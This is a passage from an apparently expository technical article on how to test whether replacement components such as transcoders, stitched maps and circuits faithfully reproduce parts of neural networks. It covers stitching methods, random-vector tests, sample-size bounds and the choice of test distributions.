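For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.78 means a normalised MSE of 0.43 without mean subtraction. Rescaling the vectors could not bring it below 0.39. The per-transcoder errors are for different vectors and use a different normalisation, so we can't calculate from the table by what factor the errors grew. Even so, the first two rows are not enough to predict the last.

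The text transcoders' very low errors also need careful interpretation. *DifFRACT* attributes them to text MLPs changing their inputs less drastically than image MLPs do. Another possible reason is that the model pads every prompt to 512 tokens, so most of the text vectors come from padding and are probably easy to predict.

In the sample images, the model with transcoders preserves composition, object positions and style, but changes textures, small objects and sharp edges. *DifFRACT* concludes that the transcoders are faithful enough for tracing circuits. That is reasonable for a circuit that determines where an object appears, but less so for one that determines its texture. A baseline would also help, such as the cosine similarity between images that the original model generates from the same noise but different prompts.

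When *DifFRACT* traces a circuit, it adds each transcoder's error back in for the prompt being studied. The altered model then matches the original exactly on that prompt, however poor the transcoders are, so the match isn't evidence that they are accurate. The share of the result that passes through the error terms is more informative. In simplified graphs that explain image features, transcoder features account for 46% of the input-dependent signal and error terms for 30%, though that 30% also includes parts of the graph that the researchers left out to save computation. In the graphs for text features, transcoder features account for 84%.

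### Joining halves of two networks

A direct substitution makes sense only if both components use the same coordinates. Two separately trained networks don't, so researchers compare them by model stitching. The first half of network A processes the input, a small map T converts the result, and the second half of network B produces the output:

stitched output = B_late(T(A_early(x)))

T is usually affine, meaning that it multiplies the vector by a matrix and adds a constant. Training adjusts only T. When the stitched network is about as accurate as B, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information.

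In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show that a model can perform well after a replacement even if the two components don't compute the same function. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to recognise the background colour and ignore the digit. They then stitched the first part of the colour network to the last part of the digit network, using images where each digit always appeared on the same background colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

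Information about the digit's shape could have leaked through the colour network, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They stitched a network trained on plain patches of colour into one trained on greyscale digits, and trained the map between them to send each colour to a digit class. The stitched network was 100% accurate, compared with 99% for the digit network on real digits.

They also replaced the first network with artificial data. For each class they chose a random vector as a centre, then made samples by adding random noise to it. They fed these samples through a trained map into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. That network classifies real photographs with 76.1% accuracy.

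| Where the clustered noise enters the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before the first block | 4.8% |
| Before the second block | 4.1% |
| Before the third block | 96.6% |
| Before any later block or the final classifier | 100% |

This is less mysterious than it sounds, because the samples contain the class label: everything in a class lies near the same centre. The map only needs to move each centre to a place that the second network associates with the right class. Suppose the centres are (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the second network expects (1, 0) for class 0 and (0, 1) for class 1. The map

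T(a, b) = (0.4a − 0.2b, −0.2a + 0.6b)

sends (3, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 2) to (0, 1). A matrix can do this for any number of centres, as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Smith and colleagues also think clustering is the likely explanation. When they increased the noise around each centre so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell.

In another test, they stitched a digit network to itself and trained the map to turn every digit into the next one, so that an image of a 7 came out as an 8. This worked too, especially in later layers. A stitch can therefore score well even when it is trained to mismatch what the two halves represent.

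Smith and colleagues acknowledge that several of these experiments depart from the usual procedure by training the map on a task that the second network never learned. But the experiment with coloured digits follows it and is enough to show the problem.

A transcoder goes into the model without a trained map, so it can't benefit from one in this way. But a replacement trained on the whole model's output has a similar advantage, because it can send the later layers any vector that leads to the right prediction, even one the original component would never produce. A low KL divergence is weaker evidence that such a replacement is similar to the original, because the replacement was trained to match the model's output.

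### Matching the activations instead

Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, argue that the problem lies in how the map is trained. Task loss matching trains T to make the stitched network's answers correct, while direct matching fits T's outputs as closely as possible to the activations that network B would have at that point, without using the correct answers. Direct matching is a least-squares problem, so it minimises the same kind of error that MSE measures.

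They tested both methods on image classifiers of two designs, ResNet-18, which has 8 blocks, and the transformer ViT-Ti, which has 12. For each block, they checked whether stitching gave the highest accuracy with the block it should match, either the same block in the same network or the corresponding block in another network of the same design.

| Test | Guessing | Task loss matching | Direct matching |
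|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Same network, ViT-Ti | 8.3% | 24.2% | 100% |
| Another network, ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 35.3% | 66.4% |
| Another network, ViT-Ti | 8.3% | 10.0% | 11.9% |

The perfect scores in the first two rows are weaker evidence for direct matching than they look. When it compares a block with itself, leaving the vector unchanged gives zero error, so it can hardly fail. Task loss matching is at a disadvantage because many of its accuracies are almost equal to the original network's, so tiny differences can decide which block comes first. The third row is better evidence for direct matching. In the last row, neither method does much better than guessing.

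Balogh and Jelasity also measured similarity by the remaining distance between activations instead of by accuracy. This distance identified the corresponding block in another network in 92.5% of cases for ResNet-18 and 25.2% for ViT-Ti. It was a better guide to the corresponding block than the network's output was.

To find the reason, they trained a detector for each block to tell the network's normal activations from unusual ones, and applied it to the stitched activations. A detection score of 0.5 means the detector can't tell stitched activations from normal ones, and 1 means it separates them completely. With task loss matching, many scores were close to 1. For example, when the output of ResNet-18's last block was stitched in place of its first block's output, the network kept its full accuracy, but the detection score was 1.00. The trained map had produced vectors that never normally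 occur in the network but still led to the right answers. With direct matching, the stitched activations looked normal whenever the stitched network was accurate.

This is a good argument for keeping vector-level error. A low squared error means the replacement's output is close to vectors that the later layers normally receive, which a low loss alone doesn't guarantee. Balogh and Jelasity's version of direct matching combines both kinds of evidence by fitting the map to the activations and then measuring the whole network's accuracy. Researchers who train a transcoder on squared error and then test it by substitution do much the same.

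Direct matching still can't detect when two networks rely on different properties of the input that always occur together in the test data. Suppose network A outputs x₁, network B outputs x₂, and x₁ = x₂ in every test image. The identity map then has an MSE of zero, even though the networks use different properties.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) found this in practice in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained a network on small photographs in which the colour of one added pixel indicated the class, and stitched it into a network trained on the ordinary photographs. In the deep layers, both direct matching and the methods that train the map on the output gave high similarity.

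Athanasiadis and colleagues solve this by fitting the map on different inputs. They start with random noise and adjust it until network A represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image. If A uses only the coloured pixel, the rest of the adjusted image can remain noise, and B will respond to it differently than to the real image. They fit the map to reproduce B's responses to these adjusted images, then test the stitched network on normal ones. For the network that relied on the pixel, the similarity quickly dropped to chance level in deeper layers. They tested only image classifiers, and they point out that nobody has an independent measure of true functional similarity to check the results against.

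### When similar vectors guarantee similar function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations functionally similar for a task if, once you know either one, the other adds no information about the correct answer. They call them representationally similar if, once you know either one, the other adds no information about the whole input. They prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task whose correct answer depends only on the input.

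Two networks can be functionally similar without being representationally similar. If one represents a bird's shape and another represents its shape and colour, they are functionally similar for any task that needs only the shape. They aren't representationally similar, because the second representation can be mapped to the first, but the colour can't be recovered from the first. This is why Almudévar and Ortega require stitching to work in both directions.

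In practice, what counts as information depends on which maps are allowed, such as affine maps or only rotations. With some assumptions about the form of the error, Almudévar and Ortega turn representational similarity into a familiar score:

similarity from Z₁ to Z₂ = 1 − (lowest MSE of any allowed map from Z₁ to Z₂) / (variance of Z₂)

The score is the variance explained by the best allowed map, calculated in both directions and taking the lower value. Allowing more maps can raise the score but never lower it, so two representations can look different when only rotations are allowed but identical when all affine maps are.

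One study compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that the stitched network kept at least 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also reached that threshold. Variance explained near its maximum was therefore sufficient for preserving accuracy, but not necessary.

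When a researcher puts a transcoder straight into a model, the only allowed map is the identity, so the score is the ordinary variance explained. At a score of 1, the guarantee is trivial because the later layers receive the same vectors. Below 1, the theorem sets no limit on how much the output can change. Removing the second block of the three-block transformer gives a normalised MSE of only 0.0001 on the stream, without mean subtraction, but reverses the answer. Almudévar and Ortega's experiments suggest that such cases are rare near the maximum score, but those experiments used fitted maps and networks without attention. Researchers still need the substitution test to find out whether a variance explained of 0.9 is good enough for a transcoder in a language model.

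## How many test inputs are enough

Premise 5 is that what holds on the test inputs also holds across the distribution they came from. The number of inputs needed to justify this depends on the kind of function and on the claim. A few hundred can prove that two linear maps are equal everywhere, but no finite number can prove this for two ReLU networks whose weights the tester doesn't know. The claim that two functions agree on most inputs is much easier to support.

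### Linear maps

Suppose the original f returns its input unchanged, and the replacement g multiplies its input by the matrix diag(1, −1), which flips the sign of the second coordinate. Both return (1, 0) for the input (1, 0), so a test on that input gives a cosine similarity of 1 and a mean squared error of 0. But for the input (0, 1), f returns (0, 1) and g returns (0, −1).

If two linear maps agree on one vector, they also agree on all its multiples, but they can differ in every other direction. In a space with d dimensions, the first test vector leaves d − 1 directions free. Each further vector removes one more, unless it is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. After d linearly independent vectors x₁, …, x_d, no free direction is left. Every input x is then a weighted sum c₁x₁ + … + c_d x_d, and linearity gives

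f(x) = Σ cᵢ f(xᵢ) = Σ cᵢ g(xᵢ) = g(x)

For GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional vectors, 768 such inputs are enough, or 769 if the maps also add a constant. The inputs have to be independent. A million test vectors that all lie in a 700-dimensional subspace leave 68 dimensions untested.

### One random vector

A random input is an exception to this count, because in exact arithmetic one vector of independent Gaussian random numbers exposes any difference between two linear maps with probability 1. The maps f and g agree on x only if Δx = 0, where Δ is the matrix of g minus the matrix of f. In the example, Δ = diag(0, −2), so they agree only when the second coordinate of x is 0. For any non-zero Δ, the vectors with Δx = 0 form a subspace with fewer than d dimensions, which has no volume, like a line in a plane. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017) prove in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient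 and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* that a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers lands in this subspace with probability 0.

This is compatible with the count of d vectors. Infinitely many wrong replacements pass the test for any given x, but each of them fails on almost every other x. The tester therefore has to draw x independently of the two maps. Someone who knows that the test vector will be (0.6, 0.8) can add any multiple of (0.8, −0.6) to a row of g's matrix without changing g's output on that vector, since 0.8·0.6 − 0.6·0.8 = 0. Similarly, a replacement trained on the test inputs can pass the test even if it is wrong on other inputs.

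The idea comes from Freivalds' test, a 1977 method for checking whether the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. The tester draws a vector ω of random zeros and ones and compares A(Bω) with Cω. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, which is much less work than computing AB. If AB and C differ, the test misses the difference with probability at most 1/2. This is because AB − C has a non-zero entry in some column j. With the other coordinates of ω fixed, changing ωⱼ from 0 to 1 changes (AB − C)ω, so at most one of the two values can make it zero. If AB − C is diag(0, −2), the test fails exactly when the second coordinate of ω is 0, which is half the time. After k independent runs, the probability of a miss is at most 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 runs.

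Any fixed test misses some faults. Ji and colleagues give the example of a matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and a memory fault that swaps its columns, so the rows become (6, 5) and (6, 7). The row and column sums stay the same, so checking only those sums cannot detect the fault. The row sums are the matrix's output for the input (1, 1), so testing with that input also misses the fault. The input (1, 0) reveals it, because the correct matrix gives (5, 7) and the faulty one gives (6, 6).

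### Tolerance and high dimension

The guarantee weakens once the tester allows a tolerance, as any test of a trained replacement must. Suppose two outputs count as equal when no coordinate differs by more than ε. Ji and colleagues show that one vector of standard Gaussian numbers then misses the difference with probability at most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1

Here σ is the length of the longest row of Δ, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. With ε = 0.1, a replacement that reverses the second coordinate has σ = 2 and goes undetected 4% of the time. A replacement that only shrinks that coordinate by a fifth has σ = 0.2 and goes undetected 38% of the time.

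The test is even weaker in high dimensions. Suppose f is the identity in d dimensions, g reverses one direction, and the input is a random vector of length 1. The squares of the input's coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d. The input's component along the reversed direction is therefore typically about 1/√d long, and the error is twice that.

| Dimensions (d) | Typical error length (2/√d) | Normalised MSE, mean not subtracted (4/d) | Average cosine (1 − 2/d) | Chance that one input's error is below 0.05 |
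|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 0 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 20% |
| 768 | 0.072 | 0.005 | 0.997 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.9998 | 99% |

In 768 dimensions, a replacement that reverses one direction still has an average cosine similarity of 0.997 with the original. Checking the largest error detects the reversal quickly, since the chance that 20 random inputs all have errors below 0.05 is less than one in 500,000. The mean squared error stays at about 0.005 whether the test uses 20 inputs or 20 million, because adding inputs makes the average more precise but doesn't make it more sensitive to the reversed direction.

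### A formula for the average error

For linear maps, we can calculate the expected squared error exactly. The error on x is Δx. Its squared length is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix (Δx)(Δx)ᵀ, which equals ΔxxᵀΔᵀ. Since Δ is the same for every input, averaging affects only the xxᵀ in the middle:

mean of ‖Δx‖² = trace(ΔΣΔᵀ), with Σ = E[xxᵀ]

E stands for the average over the test distribution. The diagonal of Σ holds the average square of each input coordinate.

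Suppose the first coordinate is 1 or −1 and the second is 0.01 or −0.01, with random independent signs. Then Σ = diag(1, 0.0001). For Δ = diag(0, −2), ΔΣΔᵀ is diag(0, 0.0004), so the expected squared error is 0.0004. The original outputs have an average squared length of 1.0001, so the normalised MSE (without mean subtraction) is about 0.0004, even though g reverses one of the two directions. If the second coordinate were as large as the first, the normalised MSE would be 2.

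The number of test inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so testing more inputs from the same distribution can't reveal the problem, but knowing Σ can. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the average square of the input along its weakest direction. The trace is at least λ times the sum of the squared entries of Δ, so this sum is at most the expected squared error divided by λ. Here the limit is 0.0004/0.0001 = 4, which is the square of the −2 in Δ. If λ is zero, the error puts no limit on this sum.

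Engineers use this formula when they quantize a language model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. A linear layer stays linear when its weights are quantized, so the formula holds exactly. According to the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), every method it covers that uses sample data relies on the matrix Σ, up to a constant factor.

*When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) derives when the replacement with the lower error on sample data can have the higher error on new data. Adding independent noise with an average square of α along a direction u of length 1 raises a replacement's expected error by α‖Δu‖². The ranking reverses when the better replacement's error rises by more than the other's increase plus the original gap between them. In the setting above, for example, diag(1.03, 1) has an expected error of 0.0009 and diag(1,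 −1) has 0.0004, so diag(1, −1) looks better. Noise with an average square of 0.0002 on the second coordinate raises the error of diag(1, −1) to 0.0012 and leaves the other at 0.0009. This noise increases the coordinate's typical size only from 0.01 to 0.017.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect on a small Llama model quantized to 3 bits. They made 560 single-layer changes that each lowered the layer's squared error on sample text, but 413 of them made the model worse at predicting other text from the same dataset. When they started from a different quantization method, 264 of 560 changes made it worse. New inputs can't fully explain this, because in a smaller experiment 18 of 32 such changes made predictions worse on the sample text itself. Premise 4 failed in those 18 cases, since a smaller error in the layer's output didn't mean a smaller effect on the model.

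The matrix Σ also gives the linear baseline for an MLP. The map y ≈ Ax has the lowest squared error when the average of (y − Ax)xᵀ is zero, so

A = E[yxᵀ]Σ⁻¹

Appending a 1 to every input lets the map add a constant. In the earlier example with inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3 and outputs 8, 8, 10 and 14, Σ is diag(5, 1) and E[yxᵀ] is (5, 10), so A = (1, 10), which is the line 10 + x. Fitting the baseline takes many more than d + 1 inputs, because with d + 1 or fewer a linear map can usually match any function exactly, as 8 + 2x did on the inputs 1 and 3.

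### Polynomials

A random test also works for polynomials. The difference between two one-variable polynomials of degree k or less is also a polynomial of degree k or less, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at most at k points. For example, x³ and x³ + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) agree only at 1, 2 and 3. If two such polynomials agree at k + 1 different points, they are therefore equal.

With several variables, the difference can be zero at infinitely many points, as x₁x₂ is on both axes. Suppose the difference has total degree k and is not zero everywhere, and the tester picks each coordinate independently and uniformly from a set of s numbers. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, the difference is then zero at the chosen point with probability at most k/s. For x₁x₂ and whole numbers from 0 to 99, the bound is 2%, and the exact probability is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. A linear map has degree 1, so picking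 each coordinate from 0 and 1 gives the bound of 1/2 in Freivalds' test.

Proving with certainty that two polynomials are equal takes about as many well-chosen inputs as a polynomial of their degree has coefficients. A polynomial of degree 2 in 768 variables has 296,065 coefficients. A test that tolerates small errors can also miss large differences at inputs it didn't include. For example, adding x¹⁰⁰ to a replacement changes its output by less than 0.00003 for x between 0 and 0.9, but by 1 at x = 1.

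### ReLU networks and silent units

A polynomial that is zero throughout some region is zero everywhere, but a ReLU network can be zero over a large region and not outside it. Take any replacement that matches f on every test input, and add one hidden neuron (a unit) to it:

g(x) = f(x) + c·ReLU(w·x − b)

If b is at least as large as w·x for every test input, the new unit always outputs zero and the measured error is exactly zero. On inputs where w·x exceeds b, the error is proportional to c, which can be any number.

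The missed inputs can come from the test distribution itself. Suppose D is uniform from −10 to 10, and the largest of 1,000 random test inputs is 9.98, which is about what one would expect. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) and

g(x) = ReLU(x) + 1,000,000·ReLU(x − 9.98)

The measured MSE is 0, but the true MSE over D is about 133,000. At x = 10, g is off by 20,000.

Training is unlikely to produce a weight of a million, but units that stay inactive throughout a test are realistic. A transcoder feature that activates on one token in ten million has a 90% chance of never activating in a test on a million independently drawn tokens. If it never activates, the test provides no evidence about what the feature adds to the output.

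A single extra unit affects every input on one side of a boundary. Deeper networks can confine the difference to a small cube, as Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) show in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. Dividing each side of a d-dimensional cube into ten parts gives 10ᵈ smaller cubes. A test with fewer than 10ᵈ inputs leaves at least one of these cubes empty and would miss a difference confined to it.

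Berner and colleagues use such bumps to calculate how many samples a learning method needs to recover every ReLU network of a given size to within 1/1024 on all inputs. For networks with 15 input coordinates, seven layers of at most 45 neurons, and weights no larger than 2, the number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. This is true even if the method chooses each sample based on the earlier ones. The same problem applies to testing, because a network that is zero everywhere and one with a bump give identical outputs if every sampled input misses the bump.

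A low average error is much easier to achieve, because the number of samples it requires grows only polynomially with the number of input coordinates. In one illustration, a network trained on 1,000 samples of a rapidly varying function had an average error of 0.0028 but a largest error of 0.19, almost 70 times as high.

Their theorem describes the worst case, and they leave open how typical that case is. Carlini and colleagues' extraction attack recovered small trained networks from their outputs, so real networks can be far easier to identify. A limit on how fast the error can change would also help. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, and every possible input is within a distance r of a test input, then the error can't exceed the largest test error plus L·r. But in hundreds of dimensions, a small r again requires an impossible number of test inputs.

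### What a run of passes proves

A tester who gives up the claim about every input can still limit how often the replacement fails. Call an input a failure if the error exceeds a tolerance ε, and let p be the probability of a failure under D. The chance that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n do pass, the tester can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

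p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Inputs tested, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% |

With n test inputs, the limit is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. It doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or on how complicated the functions are. The limit is the δ in a statement of (ε, δ)-equivalence.

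The replacement with the silent unit fails on 0.1% of inputs, which is within the 0.30% limit, and it had a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. A replacement at the 0.30% limit can still fail in most long texts. If it fails independently on each token, 95% of texts with 1,000 tokens contain at least one failure.

The formula still holds if the tester sets ε after testing, to the largest error in the sample. Carlini and colleagues did this with a billion inputs and reported δ = 10⁻⁹. A billion inputs give only about 63% confidence in that value, and 95% confidence requires raising δ to 3 × 10⁻⁹.

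The limit holds only if the inputs are independent draws from D. (*Which inputs to test on* discusses the choice of D.) Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so 1,000 tokens from one document provide less evidence than 1,000 from different documents.

Testing many replacements and reporting the best one also breaks the guarantee. Suppose 20 replacements each fail on 3% of inputs. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is 62%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, suggests dividing the permitted error probability by the number of candidates. This lowers it from 0.05 to 0.05/20 = 0.0025 and raises the limit on the failure rate after 100 passes from 3.0% to 5.8%. Stopping a test early because the results look good causes a similar problem, which Asiaee solves with wider intervals that stay valid however often the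 tester checks the results.

### Why a mean error needs a bound

The limit on the failure rate works because each input either passes or fails. No similar limit exists for the mean squared error, because a squared error can be any size. Suppose a replacement is exact except on one input in a million, where its squared error is B. Its true MSE is B/1,000,000, but it has a 99.9% chance of showing no error on 1,000 test inputs. If B is large enough, the true MSE exceeds any upper limit the tester calculates from those 1,000 zeros.

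Bahadur and Savage proved a general version of this in 1956. As *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) explains, if the distribution could be anything, an always-finite confidence interval for the mean can miss the true mean with probability arbitrarily close to one, however many samples are taken. Methods that avoid this problem assume something about the distribution, such as a known maximum, a known variance or a limit on how common extreme values are, as *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) describes.

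A test can still show that an MSE is high. Squared errors are never negative, so if the true mean is 1 or less, a single input has at most a 5% chance of a squared error of 20 or more. An error that large is evidence that the mean is above 1.

If a score has a known range of width R, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that its average over n independent inputs is within 1.36·R/√n of the true average. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so R is 2. If the average cosine over 1,000 independent inputs is 0.98, the true average could still be as low as about 0.89 at that confidence level.

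The Hoeffding interval is wide because it doesn't account for how little the scores vary. Asiaee compared it with a method that adapts to the observed variance, using versions of both that allow repeated checking. In one test, Hoeffding's inequality took 1,875 runs to confirm that 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small restore, on average, at least 90% of the model's normal behaviour on a sentence-completion task. The adaptive method took 102 runs.

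Squared error and KL divergence have no fixed maximum, but a tester can cap them, for example by counting every value above 10 as 10. Asiaee considers this often acceptable because extreme values may come from artificial interventions that push the model into unusual states. However, a tester claiming equivalence needs to know about extreme errors on ordinary inputs, so a capped average should come with the share of inputs that reached the cap.

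The other option is to find a true maximum. An MLP that follows a normalisation layer receives vectors of limited length, so its error can't be infinite, and one can calculate a limit from the weights of the MLP and its replacement, although it may be very loose. If the error's length never exceeds M and is above ε on at most a fraction p of inputs, then

mean squared error ≤ ε² + p·M²

With ε = 0.1, M = 10 and 1,000 passes, p is at most 0.003 at 95% confidence, so the mean squared error (summed over coordinates) is at most 0.31. With 100,000 passes, the limit falls to 0.013.

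## Which inputs to test on

Premise 6 is that the test distribution covers every kind of input the claim is about. If the distribution lacks some kinds, drawing more inputs from it won't add them, so a tester also has to choose where the inputs come from. The same replacement can pass on one distribution and fail on another.

Suppose the original is f(x) = ReLU(x) and the replacement is g(x) = min(ReLU(x), 1). In natural data, 99% of inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 1% are between 1 and 2.

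| Source of test inputs | Score of the replacement | Claim the source can support |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out natural data | MSE of 0.003 | Typical behaviour on data of this kind |
| A chosen subgroup (inputs above 1) | MSE of 0.33 | Behaviour on that subgroup |
| Shifted data (half the inputs above 1) | MSE of 0.17 | Behaviour under that particular shift |
| A search between 0 and 2 for the largest error | Squared error of 1 | The worst case is at least this bad |
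| Standard Gaussian noise | MSE of 0.075 | Average difference under that noise |

### Held-out natural data

A claim about typical behaviour, such as "this transcoder barely changes the model's predictions on web text", should be tested on natural data that the replacement was not trained on. The limits on the failure rate in *How many test inputs are enough* apply only to the distribution the test inputs were drawn from, so testing a claim about web text requires a sample of web text.

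If the goal is to learn what a component does on natural data, testing on other inputs can rank replacements in the wrong order. The replacement h(x) = x matches f on every natural input in the example, because none of them is negative. Under Gaussian noise, half the inputs are negative, and h has an MSE of 0.5, compared with 0.075 for g, even though h is the better choice for natural data. Training doesn't favor any particular behavior on inputs that never occur, so disagreement there may not matter.

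The natural data has to match the intended use. A test on web text doesn't support a claim about conversations or computer code. It also doesn't support a claim about security, because an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Two toy transformers with similar test losses

Testing on natural data can't distinguish between two rules that always give the same answer on it. For example, two toy transformers without MLPs learned to continue 24-letter sequences, each a six-letter block repeated four times. One has two layers, and the other has a single layer with "smeared keys", a modification that mixes information about the previous letter into each position so that one layer is enough for copying.

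| Test sequences | Loss, one layer | Loss, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences from the training distribution | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Sequences with doubled letters, such as AABBCC repeated | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Two different blocks, then the first block twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Two different blocks, then the second block twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

In a normal sequence all the blocks are the same, so it makes no difference which one a model copies. The two-layer model appears to look for the earliest copy of the next letter, and the one-layer model mostly for the latest. A sequence that starts with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, distinguishes the two rules.

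When ABCDEF continues, the two-layer model gives the correct letters a typical probability of 0.16%, compared with 48% for the one-layer model. The two-layer model does much worse than guessing evenly among 26 letters, which would give each letter a probability of 3.8% (a loss of 3.26). The one-layer model has a weaker preference between the two continuations, with losses of 0.73 and 0.99.

The sequences with doubled letters are in the training distribution, but only one block in 17,576 has this form. A test on 1,000 random sequences has about a 5.5% chance of including one. Both models have the same loss on the doubled-letter sequences, so testing on them reveals a shared weakness rather than a difference between the models. In both cases, analyzing the models' weights suggested which inputs to try.

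### Chosen subgroups

Testing each kind of input separately prevents good results on a common kind from hiding failures on a rare one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested circuits this way in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that supposedly carries out one task. Researchers test it by replacing the signals from the rest of the model with signals from a different prompt, so the circuit stands in for the whole model on that task.

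Rai and colleagues score a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one that the circuit preserves. They calculate it like loss recovered, but use this preference instead of the loss.

They made 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject but not the task itself. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants. A circuit failed to transfer if it scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The table counts pairs of variants across three language models.

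| Task | Transfer in both directions | One direction only | Neither direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one of the largest failures, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. On a test set with nine questions about the first object for every one about the eighth, it would average about 0.86, which is above the 0.80 that circuit researchers commonly require.

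The totals make circuits look more fragile than they are. If each direction is counted separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded. Also, 101 of the 136 pairs come from the box task, so the totals mostly reflect results on that task.

Subgroup tests work only if someone thinks of the right subgroups. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples automatically, by which connections matter most for each one, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test. Even good scores on every subgroup don't show that one mechanism serves them all. A circuit they built from an equal mix of addition and box prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. (*Equal outputs from different computations* takes up this problem.)

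Splitting the data into subgroups also makes the estimated failure rate for each one less certain. If 10,000 independent inputs all pass, a subgroup that makes up 1% of them has only 100 passes, so the upper limit on its failure rate is about 100 times the limit for the full set.

### Shifted data

A shifted test set contains kinds of input that researchers did not use to build the replacement. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) uses such sets to check the common practice of simplifying a model's internal vectors and interpreting the simpler version.

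One study trained two-layer transformers on strings of matching brackets, such as ([])[], with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this using attention, which compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position.

Friedman and colleagues used 1,000 training strings to simplify the second layer's keys and queries in two ways. The first kept only the few directions along which the vectors varied most. The second grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.

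The simplified model with four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unseen patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were still almost perfect. The original was about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified model with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

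A third simplification, in which each position attended only to the best-matching bracket, failed in the opposite direction. It was faithful to the original on every test set except the deeply nested one, where it was slightly more accurate. Researchers relying on it would have expected the original to generalise better than it does.

The same study covered models that predict the next character of computer code. After training on Java, the simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference, so changing the inputs doesn't always reveal a mismatch. The mismatch was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these characters to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unseen languages.

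A likely explanation is that a feature can vary little and still be important. Friedman and colleagues suggest that their simplifications kept only the strongest features, which were enough for familiar inputs. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this on a small scale. A network limited to its top two principal components, the directions of greatest variation, still identified an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature was at chance with fewer than four components.

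For example, suppose a component outputs (10a, b), where a and b are each 1 or −1 and are always equal in the training data. The outputs are then (10, 1) and (−10, −1), which lie on one line, so a simplified component that keeps only that direction loses nothing. If a and b become independent, half of the outputs are (10, −1) or (−10, 1). The simplified component turns (10, −1) into about (9.8, 0.98), which reverses the sign of the second coordinate.

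On the shifted data, the average cosine is still 0.99 and the normalised MSE (without mean subtraction) is only 0.02. If the model's answer depends on b, it will be wrong half the time, which a substitution test on the shifted data would show.

### Searching for the largest disagreement

Someone who claims that a replacement always works should look for inputs where it fails. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits:

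- The recipient circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other.
- The year circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year.
- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model, names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function.

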